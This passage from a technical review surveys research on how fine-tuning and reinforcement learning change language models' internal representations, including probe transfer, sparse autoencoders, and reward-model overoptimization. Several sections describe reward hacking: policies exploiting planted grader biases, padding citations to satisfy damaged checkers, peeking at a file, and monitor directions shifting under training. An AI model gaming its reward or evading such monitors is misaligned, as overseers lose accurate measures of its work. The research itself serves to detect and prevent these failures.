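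| What the model represents during the conversation | AUC of new truth probe | AUC of new role probe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither truth nor the role's assertions | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Truth, which the old probe failed to read | high | high or low |
| Only what the role would assert | about 0.5 | high |

If the truth probe did well, the researchers could then test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, as Harding proposes. They would alter the model's activity along the probe's direction and check whether its answers changed when it left the role.

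Sturgeon and colleagues have already written statements of these four kinds for their historical characters. They found that the direction separating falsehoods a character would believe from those it would reject was almost at right angles to the truth direction, which suggests that the model represents truth and the character's opinions separately. But they used ordinary cosine similarity, which can be close to zero even for probes that rank statements in nearly the same order, so the weighted measure would be more reliable. Repeating the work for the consciousness and chakras conversations would also take many more questions, because someone would have to write and check a new set for each conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their truth probe on 1,600 statements.

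## Experiments that retrain a model and measure what moved

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the same input produces a different vector, whereas in the conversation experiments the weights stayed the same and the input changed. Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, before, during and after training. They run the same texts through each checkpoint and compare the vectors from the same layer. Any difference must come from the update. To find out whether the difference matters, they test the model's behaviour or apply a probe trained on the old vectors to the new ones.

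### Three ways to measure movement

Many studies start from a concept direction. This is the average vector for texts that have some property, such as harmful requests, minus the average for similar texts that lack it. Computing the direction d in both versions of a model gives an angle θ between them:

cos θ = (d_old · d_new) / (|d_old| × |d_new|)

An angle of 0 degrees means the concept's direction is the same as before. The measured angle depends on how the coordinates are scaled, because a few coordinates of a language model's vectors have very large values and can dominate the sum. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that the cosine of the angle for one model, computed without scaling, ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across overlapping subsets of the same prompts. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the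 original model gave a steady 0.82.

A second measure is the distance between the two averages after the update, divided by the distance before it. A ratio below 1 means the two groups have moved closer together. That doesn't always make them harder to tell apart, because the spread within each group may have shrunk too. Suppose the averages start 10 units apart, each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, and the distance falls to 8. If the standard deviation stays at 4, the AUC of a probe along that direction falls from 0.96 to 0.92. If it shrinks to 3.2, the AUC stays at 0.96.

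Both measures require the researcher to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. It is a small network that rewrites a vector z as a much longer list of numbers, a, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs z from the list:

a = TopK(E z + b)

ẑ = D a + c

Here E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants until ẑ is close to z. Each entry of a is one feature's activity, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to respond to something recognisable, such as computer code. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

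Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint have their features in arbitrary order, so feature 12 in one doesn't correspond to feature 12 in the next. One remedy is to train a single autoencoder and use it for every version. Another is a crosscoder, which encodes the vectors of two or three models into one shared list of features but has a separate decoder matrix D for each model. If a feature has a long column in one model's D and a column near zero in another's, it belongs almost entirely to the first model.

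### Copied solutions and checkable rewards

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce solutions that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, it writes its own solutions, and a program rewards the correct ones. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, then tested 15 kinds of behaviour that neither task was meant to affect, including refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully, keeping a stable opinion, avoiding stereotypes and accepting correction from operators.

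Four models and 15 measures give 60 results for each method. Elcock and colleagues called a result equivalent to the original only if the data ruled out a shift of 5 percentage points or more.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of shift | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Shifted | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Equivalent | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Undecided | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

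Shifts under supervised fine-tuning ranged from −26 to +18 points and were largest for safety and for attitudes to human control. Of these shifts, 28 were in the desirable direction and 30 in the undesirable direction. All three shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, which became better at refusing disguised harmful requests and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but made up facts more often. Each result is an average over the mathematics and programming versions of a model, so opposite shifts in the two could cancel out, and the table may understate how much the models changed.

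One way to limit such shifts is to penalise a model for moving away from the original. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, for the next token:

divergence = sum over tokens of P × log(P / Q)

Suppose the original model gives two tokens 50% each. With the new model as P, the KL divergence is 0.02 if the probabilities change to 60% and 40%, and 0.37 if they change to 90% and 10%. The training loss includes this divergence multiplied by a strength β, so it penalizes small changes lightly and large ones heavily. Elcock and colleagues tried several strengths on two of the models and scored 112 finer-grained results.

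| Strength of penalty (β) | Shifted | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 of 112 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 33 of 112 | 4.26 points |
| 0.10 | 27 of 112 | 3.80 points |
| 0.50 | 13 of 112 | 2.29 points |

The penalty pulls the model back towards its old behaviour even when the change was good, so it cancels some improvements. Its success also complicates the comparison between reinforcement learning and plain supervised fine-tuning. Elcock and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning as anchored to the original model in the same way, so some of its advantage may come from the anchor. Even the strongest penalty preserved behaviour less well than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the anchor does not explain the whole advantage. Another likely reason is that a model trained on its own solutions has less to change than one trained to imitate someone else's.

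For seven of the behaviours, Elcock and colleagues also computed the distance ratio inside the model. Supervised fine-tuning brought some pairs of averages closer together, notably for refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning left most pairs about as far apart as before. Penalised fine-tuning fell in between. In one model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 with the weakest penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

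Across checkpoints and models, the internal change correlated with the change in behaviour for all seven concepts, most weakly for a preference for coordinating with other AI systems (0.57) and most strongly for power-seeking (−0.95). These figures are encouraging for monitoring models from the inside, but successive checkpoints of one training run resemble each other, so there are fewer independent observations than data points. Heavier training would also change both the distances and the behaviour, which could produce the correlation without either affecting the other. The correlation is positive for refusal (0.81) but negative for sycophancy (−0.78), perhaps because some directions encode the absence of a behaviour. A developer would therefore have to learn what a shrinking distance means for each concept separately.

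In some runs, sycophancy got worse early in supervised fine-tuning and then partly recovered, even though the vectors kept moving further from the original. The model had apparently returned to similar behaviour with a different encoding. In one Qwen model, instruction following did not recover. Its score was 7.4 points below the original at the first checkpoint and 11.8 points below at the last, so stopping early would have limited the damage but not prevented it.

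### New features and lost skills

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) made the two methods easier to compare by using each to train the same base model on the same mathematics data. They then tested the resulting models on other subjects as well.

| Model and test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
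| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, common sense | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |

Both methods taught mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning damaged some other skills badly. To look for the cause, Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on the base and fine-tuned models and gave each feature a score:

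specificity = size in fine-tuned model / (size in base model + size in fine-tuned model)

A feature's size is the sum of the absolute values in its column of D. A score of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means only the fine-tuned model has it. Most features were near 0.5 under both methods, but supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8 and left others that only the base model used, while reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on all three models together showed the same pattern.

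Shi and colleagues also compared the 50 most specific features at five points during training. Under supervised fine-tuning, many of the same features appeared at every point, so new features seem to form early and stay. Under reinforcement learning, successive lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning keeps rearranging the model's features. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each point, and they note that separately trained crosscoders may find quite different features. Small errors can also reshuffle the top 50 when hardly any feature stands out. The low overlap may therefore be due more to the measurement method than to changes in the model.

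The causal test used questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. In every subject, 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger were more active on these questions after reinforcement learning. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test. Forcing them to a high value in the base models let those models answer 12% to 56% correctly.

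These numbers look stronger than they are because the questions were all ones the base model had answered wrong. Any disturbance that changed its answer could raise its score but not lower it. On a question with four options, a random switch to one of the other three is right a third of the time, and several of the gains are no larger than that. The useful comparison is with the gains from equally strong changes to randomly chosen features.

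### What reinforcement learning strengthens

Using a single autoencoder for the whole training run avoids having to match features. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one on vectors pooled from a base model and all its later checkpoints. Their main experiment followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They measured each feature's drift as the change in its average activity from the start to the end.

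Only about ten features changed substantially. The changes were gradual and much larger near the output, with the largest drift rising from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. The model had mainly changed how it laid out its answers. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical formulas, and the start of a new paragraph or step. Two that grew much weaker responded to connecting words and to the things and units in a problem.

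This matters for how one reads the model's score. The usual grader accepted a correct answer only inside a particular wrapper, so Du and colleagues also counted correct answers in any format. Early training raised the strict score far more than the lenient one. They then took the untrained model and added the directions of the strengthened features to its activity at layer 27:

| | Untrained model | Untrained model with added directions | Model after reinforcement learning |
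|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the wrapper | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Used the wrapper | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Much of the apparent gain in mathematics therefore came from better formatting. The strict score was meant to measure mathematical ability, but it also depended on the wrapper, which training could improve much faster. About 86% of the growth in the strengthened features occurred in the first 50 training steps. Another 2,000 steps raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did add some real ability.

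In a second model, Du and colleagues found 29 problems that the base version got wrong on its most likely attempt and the trained version got right. When they sampled the base version 64 times per problem, it answered each one correctly at least once. Training had made good solutions more probable, but the base version could already produce them occasionally. These results come mainly from one small model and short training runs, and a much longer run on harder problems might turn out differently.

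### Old features in new roles

Turning a base model into a chat model is a broader change than teaching it mathematics. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) asked whether this change creates new features or uses the old ones differently. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied the same autoencoders unchanged to the matching chat models. The reconstructions were 7% to 8% worse on the chat models. Most of this loss came from switching to conversational text, and only 2% to 3% came from the chat model's different weights.

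The old features therefore still described the new model fairly well, but different ones were active. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two models' vectors differed most (a cosine below 0.9). For these tokens, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, only 18 to 67 were shared.

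The researchers examined refusal in one model, Gemma 2 2B. They found the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, then did the same in the base model. Only five features were on both lists. They then used the features on each list to build the best approximation to the chat model's refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average vectors for harmful and harmless requests.

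| Direction built from | Safe responses to harmful requests after removing it | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Features active in the chat model | about 10% | about 50% |
| Features active in the base model | about 70% | under 5% |

Without any intervention, all the responses to harmful requests were safe. The chat model thus appears to refuse with the help of features that already existed in the base model but responded to something else there. The base model's list came from plain text and the chat model's from text in a chat format, so the format may explain some of the difference between the lists. The 64 features also reproduced only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could include something the base model did not have, so the result does not support the stronger claim that fine-tuning only recombines old concepts.

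When retraining changes what a feature responds to, its old label becomes misleading. Suppose an engineer labels a feature "legal warnings" in the base model and uses it to monitor the chat model, where it now responds to harmful requests. The autoencoder still reconstructs the vectors well, and the feature still points in the same direction, so neither check would reveal the change. The engineer would have to read the texts that activate the feature in the chat model and label it again.

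Repurposed features may also help explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful material makes a model misbehave in areas the material never covered. As Galichin and colleagues recount, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that such fine-tuning amplified features for a "misaligned persona" that were already present in the base model. Chen and colleagues (2025) traced similar changes in behaviour to "persona vectors", directions for character traits that also existed before fine-tuning. On this account, the harmful examples strengthen a whole character, including bad habits that the examples never showed. The persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured involved the same kind of direction, but the model could return to normal when the subject changed, whereas a change in the weights would carry over into every new conversation.

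### Carrying a probe to the next model

Developers who monitor a model with a probe would like to reuse the probe on new versions of the model, because refitting it requires new labels and activations. Two studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether they can.

Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a distilled model that had learned to reason by imitating 800,000 samples curated with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person.

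The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models, but the probes' performance changed little. Their AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. On a second, unseen set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A rotation on its own should have cost something, as the earlier cosine example shows. If the two groups formed round clouds of equal size, a turn of 30 to 35 degrees would leave an old probe with 82% to 86% of the separation between them. Tsatsos converted each AUC into a separation, in units of the spread within each group:

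separation = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. By this measure the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe found in the distilled models. Part of the turn was probably into directions along which the prompts hardly vary, so it added little unwanted variation to the score. The angle was also nothing special. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation turned most of them about as far.

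However, AUC doesn't measure how often the probes raise false alarms at a fixed threshold. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the original models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The update preserved the ranking of prompts but shifted their scores relative to the threshold. An operator who kept the probe would still need some labelled prompts from the new model to reset the threshold.

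*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxic comments from a Qwen model's vectors and reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. When they perturbed the vectors to imitate a model update, a perturbation of size 0.02, which they describe as a turn of about one degree, reduced the AUC to roughly 0.5. If ordinary updates have this effect, every new version of the model would disable the old classifier without warning.

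The figure of one degree is wrong for the main kind of disturbance they used. The vectors have length 1 and either 896 or 1,024 coordinates. Sahoo and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate, and the contributions accumulate:

length of noise ≈ 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

angle ≈ arctan(0.60) ≈ 31 degrees

Noise of 0.02 per coordinate turns a vector with 1,024 coordinates by about 33 degrees, which is about as far as distillation turned the safety direction in Tsatsos's models. The angle would be one degree if 0.02 were the length of the whole disturbance. The sharp threshold that Sahoo and colleagues report between 1% and 2% noise therefore corresponds to a turn of between about 17 and 33 degrees.

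Distillation was harmless at a similar angle because it moves related inputs together, whereas this noise pushes each input in its own random direction. Even so, a complete collapse is surprising. Lowering the AUC from 0.85 to 0.52 would require noise in the classifier's score about 20 times as large as the natural spread of scores within each group. Sahoo and colleagues estimate a much smaller effect. They report a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at the point of failure, and at that ratio the noise would reverse only about 5% of typical decisions. One possible explanation is that a few very large coordinates account for most of each vector's length, leaving the others so small that noise of 0.02 could overwhelm them.

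That would not explain why Sahoo and colleagues also report an AUC near chance at the largest setting when they add one fixed vector to every input. This adds the same amount to every linear score, which cannot change their order, and rescaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards should change it only slightly. Until someone reproduces this result, it is reasonable to suspect an error in how the experiment processed the vectors.

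The noise is also synthetic, and no model was retrained. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that the size of drift in production is unknown. They also report that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate, but they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion, so the difference may come from size. Their finding about confidence is more useful. When accuracy had fallen to 52%, the classifier's average confidence had dropped only from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence is a poor way to detect such failures because a linear classifier is confident whenever its score is large, even if the score is large for the wrong reason.

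For real updates, Tsatsos provides the better evidence, and it supports keeping the probe. It covers only successors trained from the same base model and one distillation recipe, and the chat models received plain text instead of their usual chat format. A model trained from scratch is different because nothing ties its coordinates to its predecessor's. Tsatsos cites earlier work on deliberately corrupted models in which directions for detecting bad behaviour carried over between models with the same base, but not between models with different bases.

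These results also fit the behavioural shifts that Elcock and colleagues found. A fine-tuned model can still encode that a request is harmful while becoming more likely to comply with it. A probe for harmful requests would then remain accurate, so an evaluator who tested only the probe would miss the change in behaviour.

### Forgetting

In continual learning, a model trains on one task after another and often gets worse at the earlier ones. As with failures on later data, the model may have lost the information, or its readout may no longer use that information correctly. Recovering lost information requires retraining on the old material, but a small adjustment may be enough to repair the readout.

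Refitting the last layer can help separate changes in that layer from changes in the encoder. Suppose a model classifies old material with 90% accuracy, and this falls to 60% after it learns something new. If a new last layer on the unchanged encoder brings accuracy back to 84%, then 24 of the 30 lost points came from the last layer. But the refit may also have retaught the task. To check, one can apply the same refit to a similar model that never learned the old task. If that model reaches only 65%, most of the recovery reflects information that survived in the encoder.

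The results from Shi and colleagues hint that test scores can badly understate the knowledge a model has. Their smaller base model scored 20.1% on common-sense questions with five options, about the same as guessing. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, it scored 50.5%. Mathematics problems teach few everyday facts, so the base model almost certainly had much of the knowledge already but could not use it on the test. The opposite may have happened to the larger model, which fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Training it to write long mathematical solutions may have made it worse at choosing among options, whether or not it also lost facts.

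Earlier studies cited by Elcock and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning can suppress what a model learned in its original training without erasing it. This would also explain why some behaviours return partway through training, since a model could hardly relearn a lost behaviour from unrelated mathematics problems. This evidence is indirect. A more direct test would be to refit the readout, or to retrain the model briefly on the old task and compare it with a fresh model.

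### Losing the ability to learn

Long training on changing data can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The best-documented cases come from reinforcement learning, where the training data change because the agent reaches new situations as it gets better at a game.

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, studied this in PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains an agent in rounds. In each round, the agent plays using its current policy, a network that gives a probability for every possible action. PPO then makes several passes over the recorded play, adjusting the network to favour actions that turned out well. To guard against large, sudden policy changes, it stops pushing an action's probability once that probability has changed by a set proportion.

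The experiment used feature rank to measure the variety in the network's last internal layer. Feature rank is the smallest number of independent directions that together account for at least 99% of the variation across many inputs. Suppose four directions account for 80%, 15%, 4.5% and 0.5% of the variation. The first three add up to 99.5%, so the rank is 3. If the shares became 99.5%, 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.1%, the rank would be 1, and the layer would distinguish between inputs almost entirely along one direction.

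To measure plasticity, they took the network at various points in training and trained it for a fixed number of steps to imitate the outputs of a randomly initialised network. The capacity loss is the error remaining after those steps. A network that keeps its plasticity should do equally well at any point in training, since the task is unrelated to the game.

Feature rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight simulated robot tasks. Capacity loss rose during training, most sharply around the time the rank collapsed. In three of the six games and three of the four kinds of robot, the agent's performance eventually collapsed too. More passes over each batch of play made all of this happen sooner.

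In a fully collapsed network, almost every unit in the last internal layer outputs zero whatever the input. The agent's action probabilities then depend almost entirely on the constants in the final layer, so they are nearly the same in every situation. This loses information, because no readout can distinguish situations that produce the same vector. In the rotating networks that Pashakhanloo studied, by contrast, a new readout could always recover the information.

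PPO's safeguard failed to prevent this. When two situations have nearly the same internal vector, an adjustment meant for one also changes the action probabilities in the other, even after PPO has stopped updating on the second. Poor representations therefore weaken the safeguard, and larger policy changes damage the representations further. Moalla and colleagues reduced the problem by also penalising changes to the last layer's internal activity. This is relevant to language models because the Kullback–Leibler penalty, like PPO's safeguard, limits changes to outputs rather than to internal activity. The penalty preserved much of the behaviour in Elcock and colleagues' short fine-tuning runs, but the PPO agents show that limiting outputs may not protect a representation over a long run.

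Recent experiments on language models have mostly been too mild to show whether the same collapse can happen there. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared all four base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. The vectors for each prompt had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the originals, and the old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model's representations shift. They had also changed too little to test for rank collapse. The Atari and robot agents started from random weights and learned everything from a changing stream of experience, whereas these language models had already learned most of what they needed. A fair test would train a language model for far longer on tasks that change as it improves, and measure its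 feature rank and capacity loss throughout.

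## Experiments that close the feedback loop in the laboratory

The Atari agents trained on data from their own play, so each change in an agent changed the data it trained on next. Researchers can build such a loop in the laboratory, run it for several rounds, and then repeat the procedure with the loop cut. If validity falls only when the loop is closed, the loop caused the fall. Tests on archived records cannot provide this evidence, and in a live product too many other things change at once to isolate the loop's effect.

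To keep costs down, researchers usually simulate users and patients with language models or formulas, train fairly small models, and run months' worth of updates in days. These experiments can show that a mechanism works, but how fast it would work in a real product depends on how real people respond.

### Training against a reward model

The reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second model, the policy, is then trained to raise the score that the reward model gives its answers. As training changes the policy's answers, the same reward model has to score the new ones.

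Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. The developer takes a language model, removes its output layer and attaches a readout that gives a single number:

score = η · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is the internal vector for prompt x and answer y, and η is a list of weights. The chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is then modelled as 1 / (1 + exp(score₂ − score₁)), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The referent is the quality of the answer, and the failure to watch for is a growing proxy gap:

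proxy gap = proxy score − true value

(Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, subtract the other way round.)

The gap grows partly because of noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and the true value and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then only one point better on average, because selecting for high scores favors positive errors as well as high true values. This kind of noise slows improvement in the true value but never reverses it.

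A reversal requires optimisation to move the outputs to where the reward model had little training data. In an invented example, an answer of ℓ hundred words has a true value of 2ℓ − ℓ²/4, which is highest at 400 words. The reward model was trained only on answers of up to 200 words, among which longer was always better, and it learned the straight line 1.6ℓ. At 200 words, its score of 3.2 is close to the true value of 3. If optimising the score leads a policy to write 800 words, the answer scores 12.8 but has a true value of 0. The reward model has not changed, so this failure is brittleness under a distribution shift caused by the policy's training.

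Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

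One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The distance from the original policy is d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows

best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

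where α sets how quickly quality rises at first and β how strongly it bends back down. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and assumes that the proxy score equals d, since real proxy scores rose roughly in a straight line.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Proxy score | True score | Proxy gap |
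|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.00 |

A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady progress throughout.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although below about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the original policy. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original only had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. In Elcock and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of penalty preserved old behaviour, which is useful when that behaviour was good but does not help distinguish real improvements from false ones.

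Collecting fresh comparisons addresses the cause more directly, because it trains the reward model on the kind of answers the policy now writes. If a developer retrains the reward model k times along the way, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra true score of βd log k, assuming every round works as well as the one before. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Wolf and colleagues in which fresh feedback slowed the decline, but each round brought a smaller gain. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites earlier work in which averaging several reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not eliminate it, because the models often shared the same errors.

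Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

### Newer reward models and checkable answers

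Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory bounds the true gain by a multiple of

√(min(K, log(pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted divergence from the original policy, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation has no more information to draw on and mostly exploits the proxy's errors. With p set to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the divergence worth spending but raises the attainable gain by only 41%.

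In the main experiment, the best true score fitted the square root of log M (R² of 0.992) about as well as log M (0.990), so the data hardly separate the two, but they rule out growth in proportion to M (0.571). The trend held when random noise changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that an unchanged model had already written, so their policy's representations could not change, which shows that a proxy gap can appear without drift.

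Two recent experiments trained policies against another language model that graded answers using a rubric, a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weaker grader, which agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements, with a stronger one, which agreed on 92%. On HealthBench, an outside test of medical answers, the policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. The better grader prevented a decline during training, though one might still have appeared in a longer run.

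*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test of a single correlate. It planted one bias at a time in the grader, favouring certain words, a certain format, a certain tone or self-praise, and tested each on two datasets. Policies learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations; the exceptions were one tone case and one format case. Training with the self-praise bias gave a HealthBench score of 36.1, against 47.4 for the same training without a planted bias. The paper suggests that in the two exceptions the policy rarely wrote in the favoured way for that kind of prompt, and so had little chance to discover that doing so raised its reward. If so, a flaw in a reward model can go unexploited until a policy happens to produce the answers that trigger it, and an audit based on an earlier policy's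 answers would miss it.

Checkable rewards avoid a learned grader, but they remove the correlate only if the check is complete. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven deliberately damaged checkers while an exact checker scored every output, which showed the gap between proxy and true reward at each step. Padding could satisfy one damaged checker, and the policy inflated its citations, as the paper had predicted. The true reward was lower than under the exact checker in every repetition, and significantly lower in most. Checking only the final outcome caused a different failure, in which the policy soon earned all the available reward and could then learn almost nothing from further training.

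The pattern of a checker's errors can matter more than their number. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the checker accepted the correct answer and certain wrong ones. Suppose it accepts one wrong answer on each of 100 problems. If these answers all differ, the policy has to find each one separately, but if the wrong answer is always "7", a reward for "7" on one problem makes "7" more likely on all of them. The experiment kept the rate of false acceptances fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Exploitation rose with sharing at every learning rate at which training converged. It disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, which shows that it spread between problems through shared weights. Two repairs to the checker removed the same number of errors, but the resulting policies differed in true accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. A developer with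 limited time should therefore first fix the errors that recur across many problems.

### Looking inside the reward model and the policy

These experiments measure scores, so they do not show which internal feature a reward model relied on when it went wrong. In July 2025, *SAFER* (2025) identified a significant gap in the use of sparse autoencoders on reward models. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) has since trained sparse autoencoders on reward models that score reasoning steps. It looks for features whose activity differs between steps that exploit the reward and normal steps, then removes their influence on the score.

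*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how unusual an answer looks to a reward model that compresses its input heavily. For an internal vector z, it computes

distance = √((z − μ) · Σ⁻¹(z − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for answers written before reinforcement learning. Dividing by the covariance makes a step count for more in a direction where ordinary answers hardly vary. Exploitative answers consistently appeared far from the ordinary ones, while normal answers from a policy trained in the same way stayed close. In that model, at least, the representation carried a warning that the score ignored, so an operator could monitor the distance alongside the score. A distance shows that an answer is unfamiliar, however, without showing which correlate raised its score.

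Sorting examples by reward to find such features can also pick out the wrong ones. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on a language model's activity during high-reward and low-reward reasoning. Its features separated the two groups well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation, while an ordinary autoencoder trained without the rewards scored 0.01. But the first autoencoder's features mostly reflected whether the solution was complete. Features that distinguish exploitative steps may likewise reflect some incidental difference. Researchers can check by planting a known bias, such as one toward self-praise, in a grader and testing whether the internal method finds it.

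The reward model is usually frozen while the policy trains, so its representations do not drift. The policy's weights do change, but few studies have measured what happens to its representations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) followed a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 updates on number puzzles, which it could solve honestly or by peeking at a file. When a probe was refitted at the end, its direction had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.75 with the original, a turn of roughly 41 to 58 degrees. The model's average activity moved much less (cosines of 0.91 to 0.97). The largest turn occurred when training could act directly on the probe's score. All these policies were trained with methods that use the probe to shape behaviour, so the result does not show how far ordinary reward training would turn the direction. It also comes from only one random seed.

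*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the main direction of the weight changes early and late in training. The similarity was about 0.8 in a run without exploitation and about 0.2 lower in a run with it. This comparison may help detect exploitation, but weights can change a lot without any loss of validity, as with a rotated encoder and a matching readout.

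### Training on users' approval

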